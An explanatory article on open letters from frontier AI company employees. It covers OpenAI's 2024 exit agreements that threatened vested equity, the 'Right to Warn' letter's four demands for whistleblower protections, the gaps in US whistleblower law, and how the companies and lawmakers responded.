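# Letters with specific demands from employees of frontier AI companies

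## What AI company employees had signed by spring 2024

Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other frontier AI companies (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) have published a series of open letters with specific demands, such as that a company remove a clause from its contracts or that a governor sign a bill. Each demand names who should do what, so outsiders can later check whether it happened. Earlier open letters about AI often expressed concern without asking for specific action. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask anyone in particular to do anything.

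The signers are researchers, engineers and policy specialists, both current and former employees. Most sign by name, though some sign anonymously. The group behind the first letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* of June 2024, included nine current and former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Times summary in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*.

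AI company employees see things that outsiders cannot check. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it would commit 20 per cent of its computing power to the effort over four years. It disbanded the team a year later, CNBC reported. The team's members could tell how much of the promised computing power they had received, but nobody outside the company could. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, also had the inside knowledge to judge how the company treated safety, and wrote when he left that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

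Even headcounts are hard to get from outside the company. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI risk had left within several months, but the figure was an estimate by one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes how idealistic employees run into roadblocks inside the company, and how some of them then go to a reporter or sign an open letter. In spring 2024, OpenAI employees considering either step also had to think about money, because of what the company asked people to sign when they left.

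### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids the signer from disclosing a company's non-public information. Nearly everyone in the technology industry signs one on joining a company, and many visitors do too. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the web forum LessWrong, one participant counted at least three he had signed with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a visit to give a talk. He thought this was perfectly reasonable because people who sign such an agreement can still discuss anything they learned some other way.

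A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism relies only on public information. Suppose a former employee reads in a newspaper that the company rushed out a product, and posts that this was irresponsible. The post breaks a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement, because it reveals no secret. Praising an unreleased model and including its secret test scores would break the confidentiality agreement but not the non-disparagement clause. The distinction is less clear in practice. Another participant in the same thread had met many people who said almost nothing about their former employer because they were unsure how far their NDA reached. If the agreement is itself secret, nobody else can find out how far it reaches either.

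The third term concerns pay. Technology companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units that "vest", or become the employee's, once the employee has stayed for a set time. The customary wait before the first units vest is twelve months. OpenAI cut it to six in April 2025 and later that year told staff it was dropping the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Anyone who quits loses their unvested equity. The researcher Jacob Coxon lost his stock when he left Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees regard vested equity much as they regard salary they have already received, which companies do not normally ask them to return.

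For many OpenAI employees, equity made up most of their expected pay, and the company was worth about $80 billion in May 2024. Because OpenAI was private, employees had to wait for a "tender offer", in which the company arranges for staff to sell their units to investors, whereas Google employees can sell vested stock on any trading day. A private company may go years between tender offers, and it decides who takes part. Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, by then running his own start-up, who called his locked-up units a "huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was stressed about what would happen to them.

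### The exit papers

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), published by the American news site Vox on 17 May 2024, revealed what OpenAI had been asking employees to sign when they resigned. Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had left that week, and readers had been wondering why former staff said so little. Five days later, Piper followed up in Vox with hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

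The procedure began on the first day of employment, when new hires agreed in writing to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose all their units, including vested ones. In a general release, a departing employee and the company usually give up their legal claims against each other, so a new hire skimming the paperwork had no obvious reason to expect anything worse.

Employees who resigned received a separation letter that restated the 60-day condition. It was signed by Jason Kwon, later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice president of people. The release came with the letter and was signed by the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Besides a waiver, it required employees never to criticise OpenAI and to keep the agreement secret, so that even acknowledging its existence was a breach. In return, employees got to keep vested equity they had already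 earned.

The secrecy clause helped keep the terms from becoming public. Someone who had signed could not warn a colleague who was about to resign, or explain to a journalist why they had no comment. According to Kwon, the equity provision dated from 2019, so it stayed out of the press for about five years.

The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven. One of the two employees asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within the seven days. The other asked for two more weeks and got an email that said "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that the company was following the rules. Piper asked four specialists in employment and labour law about that last claim. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes,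 called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. After one person declined and went to a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers that dropped the threat to cancel his units and instead barred him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the units but have no way to sell them. For someone who needs the money, the two threats have much the same effect, though under the second OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity.

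Like the exit papers, the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023, contained the 60-day rule. They also gave the company two broader powers. It could reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and it had full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Piper found three signatures on the signature page, all by Sam Altman as chief executive.

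It is unclear whether a court would have enforced any of these terms, and the question never went before a judge. A departing employee's lawyer could have argued that a contract requires an exchange, and that OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. The lawyer could also have argued that a promise to sign "a general release" does not oblige anyone to accept whatever terms the company later puts in it. OpenAI's lawyers could have answered that the units had carried the condition from the start. Employees had understandable reasons to sign rather than test these arguments. Someone with a week to decide would have had to find a lawyer, get an opinion on an unusual contract, and risk what might be millions of dollars on that opinion.

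### What one refusal was worth

Kokotajlo did not sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and states should control AI, and he resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he was leaving OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

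Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity he gave up was hard to value but probably came to at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Another participant pointed out that this could mean the family had either $100 or $15 left for every $85 it gave up. Kokotajlo replied that he meant $15.

TIME later put the equity at approximately $2 million. If that was 85 per cent of everything the family had, their total was about $2.35 million (2 ÷ 0.85), and refusing to sign left them with roughly $350,000. On the milder reading, they would have kept about $2.35 million after the loss. Both inputs are inexact, because there was no market to price the units and Kokotajlo's figure was an offhand estimate of "at least" 85 per cent. The order of magnitude is probably right, and it fits Piper's remark that leavers stood to lose sums likely worth millions.

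The refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he could not publish internal test results. He admitted that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and added that media attention scared him a bit.

The thread had begun with a proposal that people who fund AI safety work should repay part of what Kokotajlo had lost, to reward him and encourage the next person to refuse. Participants then asked whether the money would have done more good if he had signed, kept it and given it away. One thought the refusal was clearly worth it, because a secret promise never to criticise a leading AI company ought to disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, especially in policy work. Another suggested that donors pay for a lawsuit. He thought a court would probably strike down the threat to vested equity, and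 that a precedent would protect every former employee, including those no donor would ever hear about. Some participants first guessed that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, which everyone loses on quitting, because they had not come across a company that threatened to take away vested equity. One of them later corrected himself.

### Apology and release

OpenAI first responded after Piper's report was online. A spokesperson wrote that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

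Altman posted an apology the next day, 18 May. He repeated that the company had never clawed back any vested equity ("vested equity is vested equity, full stop") but conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. He wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed.

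The second Vox report made Altman's account harder to accept, because his name was on the incorporation documents and Kwon's was on the separation letter. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew about the clauses. But chief executives sign many long documents, and his signature shows that he approved the terms, not that he read them. Still, these clauses were not boilerplate that a busy person could safely assume was harmless. Piper asked OpenAI how they could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

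On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told its former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, the company also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the ban on recruiting former colleagues. A spokesperson said OpenAI would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Under the memo's terms, Kokotajlo would also keep his units, though he could not have known this when he decided in April to give them up.

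The release did not cover former employees whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Senior people with their own lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated such a clause, and their criticism would also carry the most weight. This exception may explain why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees had been released, while other coverage gave the impression that all of them had.

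Piper called the release a huge step forward from the first apology, but pointed out that OpenAI had promised not to cancel units without promising to let everyone sell them. Asked about tender offers, a spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That did not address the case of the former employee whom the company had threatened with exclusion for declining to sign a paper. Former employees told Piper that they were still nervous, because the incorporation documents gave OpenAI so many ways to punish a critic that giving up any one was not very reassuring.

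### Where whistleblower law stopped

The May release also left every confidentiality agreement in place. Companies have good reasons for these agreements. An AI company, for example, needs to protect a model's inner workings from rivals or hostile governments that could use them to copy it. But the same agreement also covers a test result that worries an employee. A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to a person able to act on it, often has to disclose non-public information. The law protects some people who do this, whatever they have signed, but in 2024 that protection depended almost entirely on whether the employee had reason to think somebody was breaking the law.

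California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, had one of the country's broader whistleblower statutes. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code prohibits employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee can be wrong about the facts but must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The section does not protect employees who report conduct they believe is lawful but very dangerous, or who take their concerns to a newspaper.

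Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Instead, it has protected reports on particular subjects, usually in industries it already regulates. Workers at nuclear plants and airlines, for example, are protected when they report breaches of their industry's safety rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud on shareholders, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report suspected violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In spring 2024, no federal statute specifically protected reports about the safety of AI models.

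In May 2024, an employee of a frontier AI company who found that executives were lying to investors about revenue could report it, and she would have a case if the company fired her. Another employee might find that a model about to go on sale gave competent help with making a weapon, and that management had seen the results and set a launch date anyway. He could still go to his superiors, but if they fired him for it, he would struggle to name the law he thought they were breaking, because no American statute required the company to run that test or to hold the model back after a bad result. The superalignment team's missing computing power, if it was missing, would have raised the same difficulty, because OpenAI had promised it publicly and a company can break a public promise without breaking the law.

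An employee with a safety concern could try to tie it to a violation of existing law. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to submit reports, including the results of their safety tests. An employee who knew that the company was hiding such a result from the government might have had a violation to report, but not if the company had disclosed the result and then ignored it. An employee could also try to present a safety problem as fraud. In 2021, Frances Haugen took internal research on the harms of Facebook's products to the Securities and Exchange Commission and complained that the company had misled its investors. A lawyer might have built a similar complaint on a broken safety promise, but the employee would have had to risk their career on an untested legal theory.

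The rules on exit agreements also protected only speech about unlawful acts. Under a California law in force since 2022, a separation agreement may not prevent a former employee from talking about unlawful acts in the workplace, and the employer must allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would barely have met that minimum. The law overrode the lifelong ban on criticism for a former employee who wanted to describe harassment or fraud, but not for one who wanted to say that the company was building something dangerous and doing it carelessly. Two weeks after OpenAI's apology, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up the latter case in the Right to Warn letter. They addressed it to the companies, which could change their own contracts without waiting for a legislature.

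## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. The letter is less than two printed pages long and accuses no company by name. Most of it argues that people who work at AI companies need more freedom to talk about risk, and it ends with four principles that the signers wanted every frontier AI company to commit to.

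The group has said little in public about how it wrote the letter. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders find legal advice, traces the group back to the attention that Kokotajlo's forfeited equity drew in May. Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo free legal services after the Vox report, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to people who felt the same way. The week after the letter came out, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees. Only seven former OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so at least eight of his clients had not signed, even anonymously.

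### The argument

The signers began with risks that the companies had already admitted, from worsening inequality, manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could end in human extinction. They supported this with nine footnotes, of which three quote OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three quote governments, and three quote public statements by researchers and campaigners. The OpenAI footnote quotes the company's promise to "operate as if these risks are existential", so OpenAI could not easily accuse its former staff of inventing the danger.

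The signers wrote that AI companies had non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not trust all of the companies to share it voluntarily, because oversight could cost the companies money.

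Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave an example in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* (2024). Hilton thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities, was thorough and well drafted. But he said the company was under commercial pressure, and the teams running the tests might not get enough time to do them properly. If that happened, the public would have no good way to find out, and an employee who noticed could complain only to OpenAI.

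The signers also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could provide adequate oversight. They gave no example, but OpenAI was the obvious one. A nonprofit board controlled the company and was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board fired Altman over concerns about his candour, but within days he had returned and most of the board had left. Carroll Wainwright, who left OpenAI around the time he signed, said his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned".

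The signers argued that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public. They saw this role as a stopgap. Kokotajlo also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry. Saunders (2024), another signer, asked the US Senate that September for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency, and attached the letter to his testimony.

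The letter argued that employees could not hold the companies accountable, for three reasons. Broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns outside the company. Whistleblower law dealt mainly with illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal. Some of them also feared retaliation for speaking up.

Other former employees' accounts support the point about confidentiality, though they also suggest that contracts are only part of the problem. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had signed the non-disparagement clause but doubted that it had affected her much. In comments that Mowshowitz also reprinted, she listed what she thought held back criticism most, starting with confidentiality agreements. Next were the companies' informal powers, such as being less keen to collaborate with a critic or making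 life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. She also mentioned that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than advocates. A company can quickly rewrite its confidentiality agreement, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it had stopped penalising critics informally.

The signers did not trust the companies to share information voluntarily, yet they asked the same companies for voluntary promises. Saunders addressed this in a clause-by-clause commentary, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, which describes the demands as "principles, not laws". They show where the signers wanted law and company policy to go. Although they leave details open, employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly keeping to them. A written promise not to retaliate might also help a dismissed employee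 in court, where she could try to argue that she had relied on it.

### The four demands

The first demand is that a company not make or enforce any agreement that forbids employees to criticise it over risk, and not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. To meet the demand in full, it would also have had to release former employees from mutual non-disparagement clauses, at least for criticism about risk, because the demand covers "any agreement".

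It is less clear what counts as a vested economic benefit. Vested units must count, but the chance to sell them may not. CNBC, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that in at least two tender offers OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million of their units and former employees up to $2 million. A lower limit for all former employees does not single out critics. Barring one critic from a sale, as OpenAI once threatened to do to an employee who left, would single that person out, but the company could argue that access to the sale was never a vested benefit.

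The term "risk-related" is also ambiguous. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it later. That covers a former employee who thinks a model is unsafe, but it may not cover one who thinks the chief executive is dishonest, even if that is her only reason for doubting the company's safety promises. The version of the demand in Saunders's commentary does not have this restriction and protects all criticism of the company. He may have been working from an earlier draft, in which case the group narrowed the demand before publishing it.

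The second demand is for a "verifiably anonymous" way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders's example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing. In his good example, no single person can suppress a report because it goes simultaneously to every director, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the concern falls within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body that has no regulatory power.

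"Verifiably" presumably means that employees should not have to take the company's word that nobody is logging their names. A company could let an outside organisation run the system, or use software that independent experts can inspect. Neither helps much if the content of a report reveals who wrote it. For example, if only four people have seen a test result and one of them reports it, management will know the report probably came from one of those four.

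The signers did not say which independent organisation they had in mind. Saunders thought it should have no incentive to play down problems and should be required to keep the company's secrets. He also wanted it to be credible enough to announce publicly that it had received several worrying reports about a company, without giving details. In June 2024 the closest equivalent in the United States was the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department that tested models and had no regulatory powers. A company that wanted to comply immediately would have had to find an organisation willing to receive the reports.

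The third demand is that a company support "a culture of open criticism" and let employees raise concerns about its technology with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected". To comply, a company would have to narrow its confidentiality agreement. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff say openly in internal discussions that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but would still breach the agreement.

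How much this lets employees disclose depends on how "trade secret" is defined. Saunders uses the term to mean information about a system's inner workings that another organisation could use to copy it. Under that definition, an employee can disclose that a model failed a safety test. US federal law defines the term much more broadly, to include almost any business information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's lawyers could argue that test scores for an unreleased model qualify. The signers did not specify who decides what protection is appropriate.

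An outsider would struggle to check whether a company has a culture of open criticism. Saunders imagines two companies that encourage staff to post once a month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all", but one of them quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. From outside, the two would look much alike at first, and later the one that reprimands staff would just seem to have happier employees. He would not protect every kind of post, such as an employee's complaints about her manager.

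The fourth demand, which caused most of the trouble, is that a company not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Saunders takes this to cover all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. The signers added that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees should keep their freedom to go to the public. To comply, a company would have to promise not to use its usual remedies against someone who leaks its secrets. The signers did not define "adequate" or "failed", or list what counts as retaliation.

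### With a channel and without one

In the earlier example, an employee's managers have set a launch date for a model that they know gives competent help with making a weapon. If his company ran the kind of channel the signers asked for, he could file a report without his name. He could attach the test results without breaching any obligation, because the company would have agreed to let the recipients see them. The directors, a regulator and the independent body would get the report on the same day. If the board postponed the launch, the matter would end there, and the public might never hear about it.

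The board might also ignore him. In Saunders's example of the fourth demand working well, company policy allows 30 days for a reply. An employee called Eve gets no reply in that time and talks to a reporter, sharing as few confidential details as possible. After that, the company may not retaliate against her. Our employee could do the same, but if the launch is two weeks away, the model will have been on sale for about two weeks before he can speak.

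A reply he disagrees with is harder to deal with. The board might write back that the testers had overestimated the danger, that a determined person could find the same instructions in a library, and that the launch will go ahead. He would think the process had failed, while the directors would think it had worked because they considered his concern and rejected it. Saunders's examples do not cover this case. The independent body could settle the question if it had the power to rule, but the signers asked only that it hear concerns.

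He might not have to wait. Saunders reads the third demand as allowing employees to disclose confidential information publicly as long as it is not a trade secret. The employee could therefore announce immediately that the company had seen bad results and set a launch date anyway, if he left out how the model works. But in the fourth demand the signers accept that concerns should go through an adequate channel first, and they do not limit this to concerns that involve trade secrets. A company with an adequate channel could reasonably tell him to use it, but he could just as reasonably reply that the company had promised to let him speak.

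The letter would let an employee go to the public at once if the company has no adequate channel for raising concerns. The only restriction is that he should not reveal more than he needs to. For example, he can tell a reporter that the model failed a weapons test without handing over the prompts that produced the weapons instructions, which would help the people he is worried about.

Many employees would be somewhere between these two situations. OpenAI responded to the letter that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. By the signers' standard, a hotline is adequate if it reaches regulators and an independent body as well as the board, and if callers can verify that they are anonymous. An employee who decided that the hotline fell short and went to a newspaper would be risking his job on his own interpretation of "adequate".

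The arrangement gives companies a reason to build a proper channel, because a company that has one hears about problems before the newspapers do. Mowshowitz, citing Saunders and Ziegler, thought the letter's goal was to get such a channel built and used. He doubted that OpenAI, at least, would build one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

### Who signed, and why

The letter lists eleven signers from OpenAI, four of whom still worked there, and two from Google DeepMind. Press counts vary. The New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted, counted nine OpenAI employees in the group, and Gazetteer SF described all six anonymous signers as former employees.

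| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All signers | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only one of the five current employees to give his name. Neither Anthropic nor Meta had a current employee on the list. The other named signers were Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright and Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said the current OpenAI employees had stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Mowshowitz thought it telling that none of them had used their names, but he also noted that the signers were a small percentage of OpenAI's current and former employees.

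Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which lists them separately from its signers. Bengio and Hinton had shared computer science's highest award, and Hinton had left Google a year before the letter. AIWI quotes Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, calling the letter "quite brave and effective", particularly because it came from the inside.

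The signers had different reasons for signing. Kokotajlo was the most alarmed. He told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. He put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February, objected to what he saw as an attitude of releasing products and fixing them afterwards.

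Nanda, by contrast, said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and no particular criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to prove itself worthy of public trust, and because he wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Ziegler, who worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021, had not been afraid to speak up there. He told the Associated Press that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the frontier companies to increase oversight. He worried that the race to sell products was now pushing them to disregard risks.

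Some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much of its effort into preventing catastrophes from AI. Critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. Ziegler, who had such ties, said the letter's authors were also concerned about fairness, misuse, lost jobs and AI that manipulates people. Hilton said he hoped to win over researchers who study bias and accountability as well as those who worry about catastrophe. The four demands mostly apply regardless of which group is right. An employee who found that a hiring tool rejected qualified women could use the same reporting channel as one who feared losing control of a model.

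### Too few details

Some readers were disappointed that the signers had not revealed more. Platformer's Casey Newton wrote that the letter contained surprisingly little about what safe AI development would look like in practice. The only specific complaint he could find in the accompanying New York Times article was Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and Kokotajlo had heard that it went ahead without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this when the newspaper asked.

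A commentary from CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, was harsher. Its author thought the signers should speak out right away rather than ask for legal protection first, and was not swayed by the money they might lose, reasoning that they were smart people who could write books.

The signers had already replied in the letter itself, as Newton acknowledged, that their agreements forbade them to say more. Even Kokotajlo, who had refused the exit papers, was bound by confidentiality. He and Saunders told TIME that confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak publicly even without a non-disparagement clause. Hilton said that an employee who went public might be fired and sued for damages. A book deal might make up for lost shares, but it would offer little protection against a lawsuit over the book's contents.

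Kokotajlo complicated this defence on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. When the hosts pressed him for examples of recklessness, he said it was tricky to give any because of his confidentiality agreement. He also said that the dangers of AGI were evident from public information, so nobody needed OpenAI's internal secrets to understand them. If so, the signers could have made their general case for caution without the fourth demand. But nobody could tell from public information whether a company had skipped a particular test last month, which was the sort of thing Hilton was worried about.

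### Leaks and trust

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the signers were asking for far too much and addressed them directly in posts that Mowshowitz quotes. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist and called the spirit of the letter sensible. But he thought that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He thought it would have been enough to ask for protection for discussions of risk that involved no confidential material.

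He also thought the letter would damage an informal bargain. Employees who worried about AGI had always been free to say so in public, he wrote, and the heads of the companies had supported them, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff now claimed a right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Safety staff would then learn about launches later and have less influence over them, which would make the products less safe.

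Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She replied that colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions because they wanted to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or stop the launch, but they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to go ahead if there was a serious problem. She also approved of Anthropic's anonymous hotline for concerns about whether the company was complying with its own safety policy.

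Askell's experience shows that product teams can tolerate a colleague who might block a launch. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate one who might describe the launch to a newspaper afterwards, which Achiam also worried about. Askell's colleagues trusted her to object internally, and her reply does not mention taking objections outside the company.

Mowshowitz was not convinced that employees had as much freedom as Achiam described. He noted that current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as if they could express views like his. In the same post he recounted the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring. Aschenbrenner said he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. The official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers.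 He had removed what he considered confidential, but the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. This is only Aschenbrenner's side, although OpenAI had not publicly contradicted it when Mowshowitz wrote, more than a week later. If it is accurate, employees could not be sure what counted as confidential, and they risked being punished for taking concerns to the board.

Achiam's phrase "carte blanche" was unfair for a company with an adequate channel, because employees would have to use the channel first and could go public only if it failed. It was closer to the truth for a company without one, where employees could go straight to the public and would decide for themselves how much they needed to reveal. By the signers' account, companies' existing arrangements were inadequate, so at first most employees would have been able to go straight to the public. The signers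 would answer that a company could change that at any time by creating an adequate channel.

Achiam's narrower alternative would have changed little for the employee with the weapons test. He could already say publicly that he was worried about AI and weapons, as many people did. He also knew the test result and the launch date, which the public did not, but both were confidential.

Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He thought the first three demands should be "entirely uncontroversial", although he wished the signers luck with getting a culture of open criticism. He rejected the charge that the fourth demand gave carte blanche, but still thought it went too far. He argued that the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage, and he did not believe any company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking and rely on people to break it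 when the danger was great enough and accept the consequences, as Kokotajlo had accepted the loss of his equity.

That asks a lot of the employee. Kokotajlo knew what he stood to lose, and he had not disclosed any secrets. Someone who published a test result would face a lawsuit of unknown size, and the people most willing to risk that would not necessarily have the best evidence. Mowshowitz partly allowed for this by distinguishing between kinds of retaliation that the signers had grouped under one word. He wrote that firing an employee, taking her equity and suing her are different things, and that it seemed highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blackball people who sounded the alarm. A company might well accept that version. It could still remove someone who had published its secrets from the next sensitive project, but she would not lose her house to a lawsuit.

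A year later, US senators drafted a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. It kept the idea that employees should be able to report dangers that break no law, but left out disclosure to the public. Legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill covers reports to government officials and within the company, but probably not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They support the bill and think this limit is sensible, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor with impunity.

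## How the companies answered the four demands

OpenAI replied to the letter on the day it came out. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. It had opened the hotline in April 2024, and its board had set up the committee about a week before the letter, so neither was a concession to the signers. The Decoder noted that Altman was a member of the committee, which made it poorly suited to handling complaints about him. Altman left the committee that September.

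### Contracts that silence critics

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. They also said the company had made workers waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. The Washington Post obtained their letter, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarised the newspaper's report.

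The Right to Warn signers had asked companies to do more than the law required, whereas the SEC complaint concerned a rule that has barred companies since 2011 from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. That may be true, but an employee whose contract says she needs the company's permission cannot know that the company would not enforce that requirement.

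Later that month, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would keep its promise of computing power for safety work, whether it would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, and how its employees could raise concerns. Altman answered publicly in a post on X at the start of August, writing that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He also restated the computing promise as at least 20 per cent of computing power for safety efforts across the whole company. That was easier to keep than the original promise to the superalignment effort, because OpenAI could now count any safety work towards it.

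Altman did not mention the former employees with mutual non-disparagement clauses, whom the May release had left out. That exception still existed two years later. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, OpenAI said it had no non-disparagement clauses "except in specific cases" where an employee had entered into a mutual one. It did not say how many such cases there were.

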